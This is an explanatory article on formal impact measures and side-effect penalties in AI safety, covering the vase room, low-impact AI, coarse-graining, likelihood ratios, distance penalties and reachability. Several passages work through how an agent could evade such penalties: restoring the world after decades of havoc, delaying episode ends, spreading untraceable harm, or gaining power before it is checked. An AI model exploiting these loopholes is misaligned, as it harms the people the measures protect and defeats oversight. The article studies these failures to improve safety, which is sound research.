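# Formal definitions of impact and side effects, and whether avoiding impact can replace learning human values

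## Goals, agents and the problem of side effects

An impact measure is a function that gives a number for how much an action, or a whole way of acting, changes the world. AI safety researchers proposed such functions because the goal a designer gives a machine commonly names a few things worth achieving and leaves out nearly everything else people want to keep. A machine that is good at reaching the goal may therefore damage what the goal omits. A side effect, broadly, is any change that the machine causes and that its task did not require, though some definitions count only harmful changes. Reducing the machine's reward in proportion to its impact gives it an incentive to do the task with little disturbance. The hope is that designers would then not have to specify which disturbances people mind, but researchers disagree about whether this can work.

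### Utility, reward and policy

A utility function U assigns a number U(o) to each outcome o, and a higher number means that the agent prefers the outcome more. Actions seldom have certain outcomes, so the agent ranks them by expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by how probable each outcome is given the action. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* the formula for an act A is

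EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes. The entry's example is a walker who faces a 0.6 chance of rain. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella therefore has expected utility 5 and leaving it 0.4 × 10 = 4. Change the three utilities to 4, 2 and 8, and the outcomes keep their order, yet leaving the umbrella now wins by 4.4 to 4. So the gaps between utilities carry information as well as their order. The scale does not: multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, never alters the advice. This matters as soon as somebody subtracts a penalty from a reward, since only the size of the penalty relative to the reward means anything.

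An agent that acts many times in a row needs a richer model. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, uses the Markov decision process, or MDP. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the textbook definition, which has five elements. In the notation usual in work on side effects they are (S, A, r, p, γ):

- S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions.
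- The transition function p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. It depends on nothing earlier than s, which is what "Markov" means.
- The reward function r(s, a) gives the agent a number at each step.
- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards: a reward k steps away counts for γ^k of its face value.

A policy π gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The value function V_π(s) is the expected sum of discounted rewards from state s onward under policy π. V(s), without a subscript, is the highest value any policy can attain from s. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the best policy from then on. In every state, an optimal agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. It maximises expected utility, where the outcomes are whole histories and the utility of each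 history is its discounted sum of rewards.

As Ding explains, the central idea of the method is to specify the agent's goal rather than its behavior. This is very convenient, but it also allows side effects to arise. The task reward is the reward function that the designer writes for the job at hand. The true objective is what the people concerned want overall, whether or not anyone has written it down. The definition of an MDP does not require the two to agree.

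### The vase room

The standard example of the problem comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase.

A five-state example is enough to quantify this. The agent starts on the left. It can walk straight across, which takes one step and breaks the vase, or go around the vase, which takes two. It can also take a no-op, an action that represents doing nothing, and stand still for a step. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it first reaches the right side, whether or not the vase is broken, and each step on the way multiplies the reward by γ = 0.9.

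| State | Agent | Vase | Reachable in one step | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | left | whole | M, Rb | 0.9 |
| M | halfway round | whole | L, R | 0.9 |
| R | right | whole | M, Lb | 1 |
| Lb | left | broken | Rb | 0.9 |
| Rb | right | broken | Lb | 1 |

No move leads from a state with a broken vase to a state with a whole one. The last column gives the value of each state for the task, with the payment counted in full on the right side. From L the agent compares three Q-values:

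- straight across: 0.9 × V(Rb) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- going round: 0.9 × V(M) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
- standing still: 0.9 × V(L) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

The plain agent breaks the vase. Going round it is worth the same as wasting a step, because the detour takes exactly one extra step and the task reward contains nothing to offset the delay. The agent makes the same choice for every discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1, not just 0.9, because going straight across is worth γ, going round is worth γ², and γ is larger than γ². Even at γ = 0.99, where the difference is less than 0.01, the agent still breaks the vase.

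### How indifference turns into damage

The agent in this example correctly predicts that the vase will be broken. It is indifferent only in the sense that the task reward is the same in R and in Rb. Indifference is often harmless in people, since someone who doesn't care about vases usually has no reason to smash one. But an optimiser compares all available policies and picks the best. If a loss in something the reward omits allows any gain in something the reward includes, the best policy causes that loss. Amodei and colleagues make the general point that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference to the others, and that an agent optimising it may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage.

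A designer who has thought of the vase can easily fix the example by adding a penalty c for breaking it, applied on arrival together with the reward for the task. Going straight across is then worth 0.9 × (1 − c), which falls below 0.81 once c exceeds 0.1. But a real room contains many other things an agent could damage. Amodei and colleagues mention shorting out an electrical socket and damaging the walls, and doubt that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption. They suggest that the designer really meant something like "perform task X but avoid side effects to the extent possible".

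According to Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, designers usually adjust the reward by hand each time the agent misbehaves. This is tedious and does not address side effects that the designer neither foresaw nor observed. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) had acknowledged, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, that handwritten penalties can be sufficient for agents in a narrow set of environments. The case for a general measure therefore applies to agents that work in a wide variety of environments.

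Amodei and colleagues give two reasons to expect one measure to serve many tasks. First, different tasks can have similar side effects. Knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is painting or cleaning. Second, side effects are probably harmful on average, because they push the world away from a status quo that may reflect human preferences. This second reason applies well to an office that people have arranged to suit themselves, but much less well to a flooded cellar, where a random change can do less damage. Amodei and colleagues also concede that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding harm to the interests of others, and that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes.

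### The frame problem

AI researchers had met a similar difficulty decades earlier, with knowledge rather than goals. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which is how to state an action's effects in logic without also listing everything the action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules. Under one, painting an object gives it a new colour, and under the other, moving it gives it a new position. If someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden, the rules do not imply that it is still blue, because they don't exclude the possibility that moving changes colour. Excluding it requires an extra "frame axiom", and for M actions and N properties the number of such axioms comes close to M × N.

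Krakovna and colleagues (2020) connect avoiding side effects to the frame problem, the challenge of specifying all the ways in which an action does not change the environment. For side effects, the challenge is to specify everything the agent should not affect. An extensive list is hard to write in either case.

The likeness is limited because the solution to the technical frame problem is a rule for prediction. Logicians have more or less solved that problem with a default called the common sense law of inertia, which assumes that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. This does not help the agent in the vase room, which predicts perfectly and still breaks the vase. An impact penalty would have to supply a matching rule for conduct, under which the agent leaves things as they are unless the task gives it a reason to change them.

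One objection from the older debate does apply to impact measures. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that the claim "most things stay the same" depends on which properties one counts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells his example, a particle is a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's fridge is on, so switching off the fridge changes an astronomical number of particles. Similarly, Amodei and colleagues warn that a spinning fan may count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how the designer represents the state and measures distance.

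### The penalised objective

Not every destructive act is a side effect. In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues compare the vase example with an agent whose task is to make an omelette. Both agents do something irreversible by default. The walker can reach its destination without breaking the vase by taking slightly longer, but the cook cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. The broken eggs are therefore an intended effect and the broken vase is a side effect, though the two are physically similar.

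This is why a flat prohibition will not do as a general rule. If a constraint forbids the agent ever to make its starting state unreachable, no omelette gets made, however high the reward for it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use a penalty, and most work on impact measures has the same form: task reward minus weight times impact. At each time step t the agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}).

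Here d is the deviation measure, s′ is the baseline (the state the actual one is compared with), and β is the weight. Choosing the baseline is a hard problem of its own. The penalty should outweigh the small gain from walking into the vase but not the large gain from breaking the eggs.

In a toy version, let d be 1 if the vase breaks and 0 otherwise, with the penalty applied once, on arrival. Going straight across is worth 0.9 × (1 − β), so the agent goes round whenever β is above 0.1. If the way round is blocked, the only route to the right leads through the vase, which makes this an omelette case. Going through is still worth 0.9 × (1 − β) and standing still is worth 0, so the agent goes ahead whenever β is below 1. Any weight between 0.1 and 1 therefore gives the desired behaviour in both rooms. Below that range the agent breaks the vase needlessly, and above it the agent never crosses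 the blocked room. If the reward for the task is 10 instead of 1, both limits rise tenfold.

So the formula contains no separate test of whether an effect is intended. The size of the reward and the weight determine whether the robot goes ahead. In the blocked room this may well give the wrong answer, because if the vase is an heirloom, its owner might prefer the robot to stay where it is. The toy measure is also unrealistic because it mentions the vase explicitly. A real measure has to assign a high value to the broken vase and a low one to the displaced air without anybody having listed either.

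### Value learning, the rival remedy

The other way to repair an incomplete goal is value learning, which infers the true objective from behaviour, choices, feedback or other evidence so that the agent can act on what people want and not only on what they wrote down. In *The Value Learning Problem*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute technical report, Soares observes that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, not necessarily as intended, and asks how to build a system that learns what to value. One well-known technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's values from their actions. According to *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), such methods assume that the person pursues those values effectively.

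The simplest value learner replaces the single utility function with several candidates, gives each a probability based on the evidence, and maximises the weighted average. Suppose the agent in the vase room gives probability q to the hypothesis that the owner would count a broken vase as a loss of c, and the remaining probability to the hypothesis that the owner does not care. Going straight across is then worth 0.9 × (1 − qc), and the agent goes round if qc is above 0.1. If the vase matters as much as the whole task (c = 1), any q above 0.1 is enough. If the owner turns out to dislike the vase, the value learner may break it, while an agent with an impact penalty still goes round. But a value learner with no candidate in which vases matter behaves like the plain agent.

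Much of the appeal of impact measures comes from how hard it is to get those candidates right. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes the hope as finding an objective that is easier to give an agent than the full range of human values. It relates this hope to a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI has to put two strawberries, identical at the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. Success would show that the AI was powerful, since such copying is far beyond present technology, and that people had succeeded in directing it to a task they chose. Low-impact research focuses on the requirement to "do nothing else". No system could obey this literally, because making and placing the strawberries moves air, uses energy and occupies a plate, so an impact measure has to set a limit on such effects.

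## Comparing the world with and without the agent

To tell whether a machine has done its job "and nothing else", somebody has to know how things would have gone without the machine. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, made this comparison the definition of impact. Their agent maximises

U = u − μR,

where u is the task reward, R is the impact measure and μ is the weight on it. They want u to have a ceiling that the agent can nearly reach without much effort, since otherwise a large enough gain in u could always pay for a large impact. R contains the agent's own probability estimates, so U is not an ordinary utility function, which causes trouble of its own.

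The baseline is the world in which the agent never started. To make that world well defined, Armstrong and Levinstein send the starting signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of interrupting it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X ("not X") is the event that it doesn't. Low impact then means that P(world | X) is close to P(world | ¬X). The designers can make X almost certain without affecting this comparison, because a conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely its condition is. The agent also doesn't have to reason about a world in which it never existed, since a blocked signal is an ordinary physical event.

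Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge a practical flaw in this baseline but leave fixing it to other work. If the signal failed, the designers would probably try again, so the agent would soon be running in the world that was supposed to lack it. Armstrong and Levinstein also put the agent in a sealed box to hide whether it is running, rather than to confine it, because news of a working AI would change the world whatever the AI did.

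Armstrong had sketched the idea three years earlier in a post called *The mathematics of reduced impact*. In his setup, a "master" AI's only action is to write the program of a "disciple", and a random event either delivers the program or erases it. He reasoned that the goal of an unrestrained superintelligence would be the most important fact anyone could know about the future, whereas knowing whether a low-impact AI exists should hardly help anyone predict anything else.

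### Atoms, weather and a close election

Raw physical difference can't serve as the measure, because every action affects everything its influence has time to reach. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Safe impact measure* that a one-gram mass on Earth accelerates the Moon by roughly 4 × 10^−31 metres per second squared, and that a sneeze pulls very slightly on atoms in distant galaxies. If R counts the particles an action affects, and all actions have the same R, subtracting μR lowers all their scores equally, and the agent chooses as though there were no penalty.

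Adding up how far the atoms move fails as a measure of impact because of chaos. Small differences grow in a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, so any action eventually rearranges most of the air. *Low impact*, another article by Yudkowsky, explains that an agent would therefore receive no extra penalty for steering a hurricane to a place of its choosing, since it would disturb the weather whatever it did.

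Armstrong and Levinstein respond by counting only effects that could have been predicted in advance. In their example, the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because of this, and Alice wins by that one vote. The effect is large, but they don't want it to count as high impact, since many trivial things could have swung such an election. If the AI can't tell which way apricots will push this voter, P(Alice wins | X) and P(Alice wins | ¬X) are practically equal, and the AI gets no penalty for the breakfast.

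The measure depends heavily on whether the agent averages over possible outcomes before or after comparing the two worlds. In a 2012 post, Armstrong has the agent estimate the two probabilities separately and then subtract. If a coin is tossed independently in each world, the probability of heads is 0.5 in both, so the difference is 0, even though the tosses disagree half the time. Naiff and Goel restate the measure for Markov decision processes and suggest, as an example, the expected value of the largest gap between any feature of the actual state and the same feature of the baseline. With n such coins as features, that gap is 1 unless every pair of tosses agrees, so its expected value is 1 − 2^−n even if the agent has had no predictable effect. Naiff and Goel want only predictable effects to count, but their example also counts unpredictable differences if chaos makes the two worlds independent.

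In the comments under the 2012 post, Yudkowsky objected that such an agent would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out its butterfly effects. Another commenter replied with a model of chaos in which a hurricane occurs if an odd number of a million small events occur, one of which is a sneeze. Once all the other events are fixed, the sneeze determines whether the hurricane occurs. But if even one of the other events is a fair coin toss, the probability of a hurricane is 50% with or without the sneeze, and the agent has nothing to cancel. Someone else answered that slight knowledge of every other event would make the sneeze informative again. It would, but only slightly. If the agent predicts each of 50 other events with 90% confidence, the sneeze shifts the probability of a hurricane by 0.8^50, which is about 0.000014.

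The appeal to chaos seems sound for effects that are chaotic, but it fails for long chains of events that a clever agent can predict. One commenter imagined an AI whose answer predictably leads a researcher to leave their partner, and which then goes to extreme lengths to reunite the couple. The AI would still have that incentive even if its other effects were chaotic.

In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, a February 2013 post, Armstrong proposed a setup designed to make chaos hide an AI's small effects. The disciple AI operates in a box for half an hour, after which an antimatter bomb destroys the contents. A cloud of chaotically moving antimatter surrounds the box. The penalty compares the world only from two hours after the start onward. If the master AI cannot predict the chaotic motion, a disciple that makes one paperclip has no predictable effect on that later world, whereas one that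 escapes to remake the universe does. An AI somewhat better at prediction than Armstrong assumed would calculate a higher penalty for the paperclip, and so would be more inclined to do nothing. He regarded this as a safety feature.

Yudkowsky asks whether restricting the measure to foreseeable effects would let the agent release environmental poisons so long as it doesn't know who gets hurt. The measure would pick up the poisoning if its variables include the total number of deaths, but would barely register it if they only track whether each individual survives. If a poison kills 100 people out of ten million and nobody can tell which, each person's chance of dying rises by only 0.00001, but the expected number of deaths rises by 100.

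### Billions of variables

That list is Armstrong and Levinstein's first concrete proposal. They call it coarse-graining, which means sorting possible worlds into cells and ignoring differences within a cell. The designers choose a huge number of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. V_w is the list of values these quantities take in world w, and two worlds with the same list belong to the same cell. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

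R = max_w | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X) |.

Worlds must be sorted into cells because a fully specified world either contains the running agent or doesn't, and so has probability zero under one of the two conditions. For the same reason, the list of quantities must leave out anything tied too closely to X. The AI's own electricity use is unsuitable, but the surrounding area's use may be suitable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. The agent only estimates these quantities, so nobody has to measure them. The hope is that no agent could gain great power without disturbing some of them. An agent that already controlled the world could set every quantity to its expected value, so the measure has to stop the agent before it gains that control.

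The formula does not do what the idea requires, because it can barely register a large change in one important quantity. Suppose the list consists of n independent yes-or-no quantities, each equally likely to come out either way if the agent is off. Each of the 2^n cells then has probability 2^−n. One vital quantity is whether a dam holds, and the agent makes sure the dam fails. Half the cells fall to probability zero and the other half double, so each cell's probability changes by only 2^−n. With a hundred quantities that is less than 10^−30, even though the probability that the dam fails has risen from 0.5 to 1.

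The same problem arises with quantities that are much more predictable than fair coins. If the agent could predict each of a thousand independent quantities with 99% confidence, the most likely cell would still have a probability of only about 0.00004, and R can't exceed the highest probability that any cell has under either condition. Adding variables therefore makes the measure easier to evade when the maximum is taken over cells, although Armstrong and Levinstein expected it to make evasion rapidly harder.

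Other ways of adding up the changes give very different results in the same test:

| Measure | Agent fixes one quantity | Agent fixes k quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in a cell's probability | 2^−n | (2^k − 1) · 2^−n |
| Half the sum of the changes over all cells | 0.5 | 1 − 2^−k |
| Largest change in one quantity's own probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum of the changes in the quantities' own probabilities | 0.5 | k/2 |

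A designer might try to fix the first measure by multiplying μ by 2^n. The penalty for destroying the dam is then 1, but the penalty for settling twenty trivial quantities is over a million. The second measure, apart from the factor of one half, is the one in Armstrong's 2012 post. It adds up the changes instead of taking the largest, and it registers the destruction of the dam at once. But it soon approaches its maximum of 1. Once an agent has settled ten harmless quantities, its penalty is already 0.999, so destroying the dam can add at most 0.001. The third measure has the same defect as soon as the agent has settled one quantity. The fourth works best here, but it ignores connections between quantities. If two safety systems used to fail independently and the agent makes them always fail together, without changing how likely each is to fail, the penalty is zero.

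The vase room is an extreme case of the filling-up problem. Suppose the list has two entries: which side of the room the robot ends up on, and whether the vase is whole. If the robot never starts, it is certainly on the left and the vase is certainly whole. If it crosses by either route, the probability of some cell goes from 0 to 1, so R = 1 whether or not the vase breaks. Going straight across is then worth 0.9 − μ, going round 0.81 − μ, and standing still 0. The robot breaks the vase if μ is below 0.9 and stays where it is if μ is above 0.9, but it does not go round at any μ. Removing the robot's position from the list fixes this, and the robot then goes round for any μ above 0.09. But the designer must then know which changes belong to the task. Armstrong and Levinstein propose ways to exempt intended results from the penalty, which bear on whether such an agent could be useful.

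Another limitation, raised by a commenter on the February 2013 post, is that a plan with a small probability of an enormous effect gets a low score. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of ending human life changes no probability by more than a millionth. Someone replying in the thread agreed that R measures only how much more or less likely each world becomes, and ignores how much the worlds differ.

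### The value of knowing X

Utility functions can supply the missing sizes. Armstrong and Levinstein's second measure takes a large set 𝒰 of utility functions and a large set ℱ of facts that are compatible with both X and ¬X:

R = max | E(u′ | S ∪ X) − E(u′ | S ∪ ¬X) |,

where the maximum runs over every function u′ in 𝒰 and every selection S of facts from ℱ. In words, it is the most that learning whether the agent started could change the expected utility of anybody in a large imaginary crowd, whatever else they already know. If one member of the crowd cares only about the dam and gives its survival utility 1, R is at least 0.5, however many other quantities there are. And if somebody gives the survival of humanity a utility of a billion, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction contributes a thousand.

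That last example depends on the scale of the utility function, which is arbitrary but determines how much the function contributes to the penalty. The designers therefore have to fix a common scale first. If they make every function run from 0 to 1, for instance, the one-in-a-million catastrophe counts for only a millionth again. So the measure can account for size only to the extent that somebody has decided how the sizes compare.

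Somebody also has to choose the set of utility functions. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI, or another superintelligence, pick functions likely to include what people care about and add a variety of others as a precaution. They exclude functions that depend directly on X. This selection uses information about human values, if only loosely.

Taking the maximum over S can bring back the chaotic effects that comparing probabilities was meant to remove, a problem they don't discuss. In the close election, S could contain the facts that the other votes are tied and that this voter chooses Alice after apricots and Bob after biscuits. Both facts are compatible with either X or ¬X. Given both, learning that the AI made breakfast moves Alice's chances from 0 to 1, and a function that depends on who wins gives R = 1. Averaging over S according to how probable the facts are would presumably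 help, and so would keeping such detailed facts out of ℱ.

Armstrong's 2012 post also describes a related measure, which compares the importance of different facts. If no powerful AI appears next year, the name of the next US president matters more than whether some complicated pattern of lights and sounds could hack the human mind, but if an AI is trying to take over, the ranking is presumably reversed. A low-impact agent should leave the ranking unchanged. Armstrong thought this was a potentially very powerful test, because an agent seeking control would have to gain it using only facts that were going to be important anyway. However, he had no clear way to measure importance.

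### Traces in a later slice of the future

If someone lived in London in the nineteenth century and no record of them remains, they probably had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein's third measure generalises this thought. It goes back to *Reduced impact AI*, which Armstrong posted in November 2013. He takes a slice of the future about fifty years on, which everything on its way to a later date must cross, and imagines an idealised version of the AI with almost unlimited computing time examining all the data in it. The penalty is the agent's present estimate of the likelihood ratio this examiner would find,

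P(data | X) / P(data | ¬X).

A ratio near 1 means that the examiner can't tell whether the agent ever ran. In the test with fair yes-or-no quantities, fixing one gives a ratio of 2 and fixing k gives 2^k, so the penalty keeps growing as the agent fixes more of them. It can also become extremely large if the agent does something that would be nearly impossible without it, because the denominator is then close to zero. In *Low impact*, Yudkowsky recalls a whiteboard proposal with this kind of denominator, under which the agent would have spent all its effort reducing tiny probabilities of huge penalties.

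Measuring impact only at one late date could allow another kind of evasion. A commenter suggested that the agent could run amok for 49 years and spend the last one putting everything back. A reply in the thread said the agent would have to restore the people with their memories and fifty years of art and engineering, and also catch up with the light that had already left the solar system. Using more precise data for places far from Earth would make this even harder. The reply answers the practical question well, but under this measure, whatever happens in between still carries no penalty if it leaves no trace.

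An examiner with all the data might detect even a harmless agent. In *Reduced impact in practice*, Armstrong (2014) describes a remedy he worked out with Yudkowsky, which is to measure how much randomly drawn data the examiner needs to reach a likelihood ratio of 90 to 1. If the agent filled the universe with paperclips, the examiner would detect it almost immediately. Armstrong's standard of harmlessness is a computer that calculates digits of the number e in a shielded room for a while and is then wiped. The agent passes if detecting it would take as much data as detecting that computer. An agent could cheat by finding out whether the computer ran and writing the answer all over the universe, which would make both equally easy to detect, so Armstrong considers requiring independent evidence for each.

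The 2015 paper turns the sampling idea into a formula. Let g^ρ be a random sample containing a proportion ρ of the data in the slice, let b be background knowledge, and let E′ be the agent's own expectation. R is the smallest ρ for which

E′[ P(g^ρ | X, b) / P(g^ρ | ¬X, b) ] > 10

or the same holds for the inverted ratio. But this R goes down as impact goes up. Suppose that the agent fixes k fair quantities and that the sample includes each with probability ρ. Each one in the sample doubles the ratio, so the expected ratio is (1 + ρ)^k. For k = 4 it passes 10 when ρ reaches about 0.78, and for k = 400 when ρ is about 0.006. Under U = u − μR the agent with a hundred times as many effects pays less than a hundredth of the penalty. The sign has to be reversed, for example by using 1 − R. Armstrong's earlier posts have the direction right, so this looks like a slip in the formula and no fault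 in the idea.

Even with the sign corrected, the threshold can cause the measure to miss important effects. An agent that fixes three fair quantities produces a ratio of at most 8, which stays below the threshold however large the sample is. If one of the three is whether the dam stands, the measure counts destroying it as no impact.

### Comparing whole distributions

Statisticians have standard ways of measuring how far apart two probability distributions are, and using one of them would spare the designers the choice of variables. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

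D(P_¬X ‖ P_X) = Σ_w P(w | ¬X) · log [ P(w | ¬X) / P(w | X) ].

Armstrong and Levinstein show that the divergence between the two distributions is useless here. In any world with positive probability given ¬X, the signal failed. That world has probability zero given X, so the fraction divides by zero and the sum is infinite. Swapping the two distributions doesn't help. The divergence is infinite whether the agent conquers the galaxy or sits still, the same defect as counting particles.

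Coarse-graining makes the divergence finite in only one direction. In the yes-or-no test, D(P_X ‖ P_¬X) over the cells is exactly k bits when the agent fixes k quantities, with one bit for the dam and one for each of the others. This is arguably a better result than any in the table, because it keeps growing as the agent fixes more quantities and it depends on how the quantities are connected. In the other direction, D(P_¬X ‖ P_X) is still infinite, because the cells in which the dam holds have become impossible. Coarse-graining also gives the dam the same weight as any other coin toss. Armstrong and Levinstein instead suggest bounded measures, such as bounded Bregman divergences, but leave open whether these would work. Under any bounded measure, an agent already near the maximum would incur little extra penalty for further impact.

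Armstrong and Levinstein also consider comparing only the general shape of the two distributions, meaning their averages, spread and peaks. A future controlled by a powerful optimiser should be much more concentrated than one without it. They worry, however, that an agent could produce a distribution that is formally similar yet highly optimised. For example, suppose that without the agent the dam has a 50% chance of failing and some trivial switch is certain to be off. The agent makes the dam certain to fail and tosses a coin to set the switch. The list of probabilities is the same as before, so any impact measure that depends only on that list is zero.

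### Paying only for the final difference

Little published work took these suggestions further in the five years after Armstrong's first post, according to Barnett (2019), in *Understanding Recent Impact Measures*. One later proposal returns to a plain distance between the actual state and the baseline but changes when the agent pays for it. It comes from Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, who call it a distance-impact penalty. Write d_t for the distance at time t. Instead of charging d_t at every step, the designer charges the change in it, with the new distance discounted:

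penalty at step t = γ · d_{t+1} − d_t.

Over an episode of T steps, with the penalty at step t discounted by γ^t as rewards are, the total is

(γd_1 − d_0) + (γ²d_2 − γd_1) + … + (γ^T d_T − γ^{T−1} d_{T−1}) = γ^T d_T − d_0.

Each distance between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The agent starts at the baseline, where d_0 = 0, so only γ^T d_T remains. If a robot lifts the vase and then puts it back, the first step adds γ to the total penalty and the second subtracts γ. Griffin and colleagues report that agents with such penalties avoided side effects in a range of small grid worlds and still completed their tasks.

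The same sum appears in reward shaping, which gives an agent hints about where to go. *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds d(s, goal) − γ · d(s′, goal) to the reward for moving from s to s′, so that the agent is rewarded immediately for approaching the goal. A distance-impact penalty has this form with the baseline in place of the goal. Shaping is popular because it leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas a penalty is meant to change it. If the sum's final term is the same for every policy, or vanishes, the added rewards cannot alter the agent's choice. A distance-impact penalty therefore works only because episodes end at different distances from the baseline.

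How well it works therefore depends on when the episode ends. In the vase room, with the toy measure of 1 for a broken vase and a weight of β, going straight across is worth 0.9 − β · 0.9^T and going round is worth 0.81. If the episode ends on arrival after one step, the robot goes round for any β above 0.1, as before. If the episode runs for ten steps, β has to exceed 0.26, and for fifty steps about 17.5. In a task that never ends, the broken vase adds no penalty, provided that distances stay bounded. Penalizing the full distance at every step tends to have the opposite effect, because the total for a broken vase grows with time, from 1 after one step to 6.5 after ten.

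An agent that can postpone the end of its episode also has a reason to do so, because γ^T shrinks while it waits. The penalty also leaves out anything that happens along the way and has no effect on the final state. If an agent cuts off a town's electricity for a week and then restores it, the agent is penalized only for the effects that remain in the final state, as measured by d. The cancellation holds for any distance d, including one that gives a displaced box the same weight as a broken vase.

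## Measuring lost options by reachability

A displaced box differs from a broken vase because the robot can push the box back. This suggests measuring impact by what the agent can still undo or, more broadly, by which states it can still reach.

### Keeping a way back

Roboticists first used reversibility to protect the robot. Many learning algorithms assume that the environment is ergodic, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other, so no mistake is final. But a helicopter that has crashed can't fly home, as Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out. They restrict a learning robot to policies that keep a way back open. Suppose that somebody recalls the robot at a random moment T. Its outbound policy π_o is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r such that

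P(the robot reaches its home state s_0 | π_o until T, π_r afterwards) ≥ δ.

The probability averages over the robot's uncertainty about how its world works, and the robot must use the same return policy for every possibility. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, the robot knows that a way back exists but not which of two equally likely places it runs through, so setting out is unsafe. They proved that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so they use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently.

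*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains a robot's forward policy for the task alongside a reset policy for returning to the start. Before each action, the robot checks the reset policy's Q-value for that action. If the value is below a threshold, the robot drops the action and the reset policy takes over. When the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, this Q-value is the probability of getting back. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78% without slowing learning.

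The reset reward determines what counts as "back". In the walking experiments, that reward was high when the simulated robot stood upright, so a robot standing upright in a trampled flower bed would count as back. To protect the flower bed too, the designer has to include it in the state the robot must be able to return to.

Restoring a system completely to an earlier state can itself do damage. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested ways of undoing AI agents' actions with software tools. If someone else had edited a file after the agent, restoring the saved copy brought back the original contents but erased that person's edits. Deleting a database table the agent had created could also erase a row someone had since added, even though this returned the database to exactly how it was before the agent acted.

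### Unreachability

To turn the ability to return into a penalty, the designer needs a number for it. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max_π E[ γ^N ],

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y. (R with brackets is this function, and R alone is still the state on the right of the vase room.) If y is one certain step away, its reachability is γ. If it is two steps away, its reachability is γ², and if the agent can never get there, it is 0. With γ = 1, travel time stops mattering and R(x; y) is the highest probability of ever arriving. A computer can find the values by working backwards from the target: R(y; y) = 1, and for any other state

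R(x; y) = γ · max_a Σ p(x′ | x, a) · R(x′; y),

where the sum runs over next states x′. This is the usual equation for the value of a task that pays 1 on reaching y.

Unreachability is 1 − R(current state; baseline). In the vase room, with L as the baseline and γ = 0.9, the unreachability of L is 1 from state Rb, because no route leads back to a whole vase. From state R, it is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19.

Keeping the start reachable gives some protection to goals nobody has written down. Suppose the true objective never gives negative rewards and uses the same discount factor. From state x, the agent could always return to s_0 and then do whatever was best from there, so the best attainable value satisfies

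V(x) ≥ R(x; s_0) · V(s_0).

A robot that has gone round the vase can therefore still achieve at least 81% of what it could have achieved at the start, whatever its owner turns out to want.

The unreachability penalty reaches its maximum of 1 once the agent can no longer return to the starting state. A robot that breaks one vase therefore gets the same penalty as a robot that breaks a hundred. If the task requires one irreversible act, further irreversible acts add no penalty. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, called this the "what the hell effect".

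Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) show the effect in a small test environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where a box stands between an agent and its goal. The agent gets 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step. On the quickest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good, and earns 45. On a path two steps longer, the agent pushes the box to the right and earns 43. A score hidden from the agent subtracts 10 for a box in a corner, so the quickest path scores only 35. Researchers still use this grid, for instance in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026).

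Both pushes make the starting state unreachable. As Krakovna and colleagues explained in 2020, the agent can push the box back from the right, but it then ends up on the other side of the box from where it started. Unreachability is therefore 1 on either path at any discount, so the agent puts the box in the corner, which saves two steps. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Krakovna argued that the example illustrates an important point about reversibility, which is that it comes in degrees. A box against a wall can still move along it, while a box in a corner can't be moved at all.

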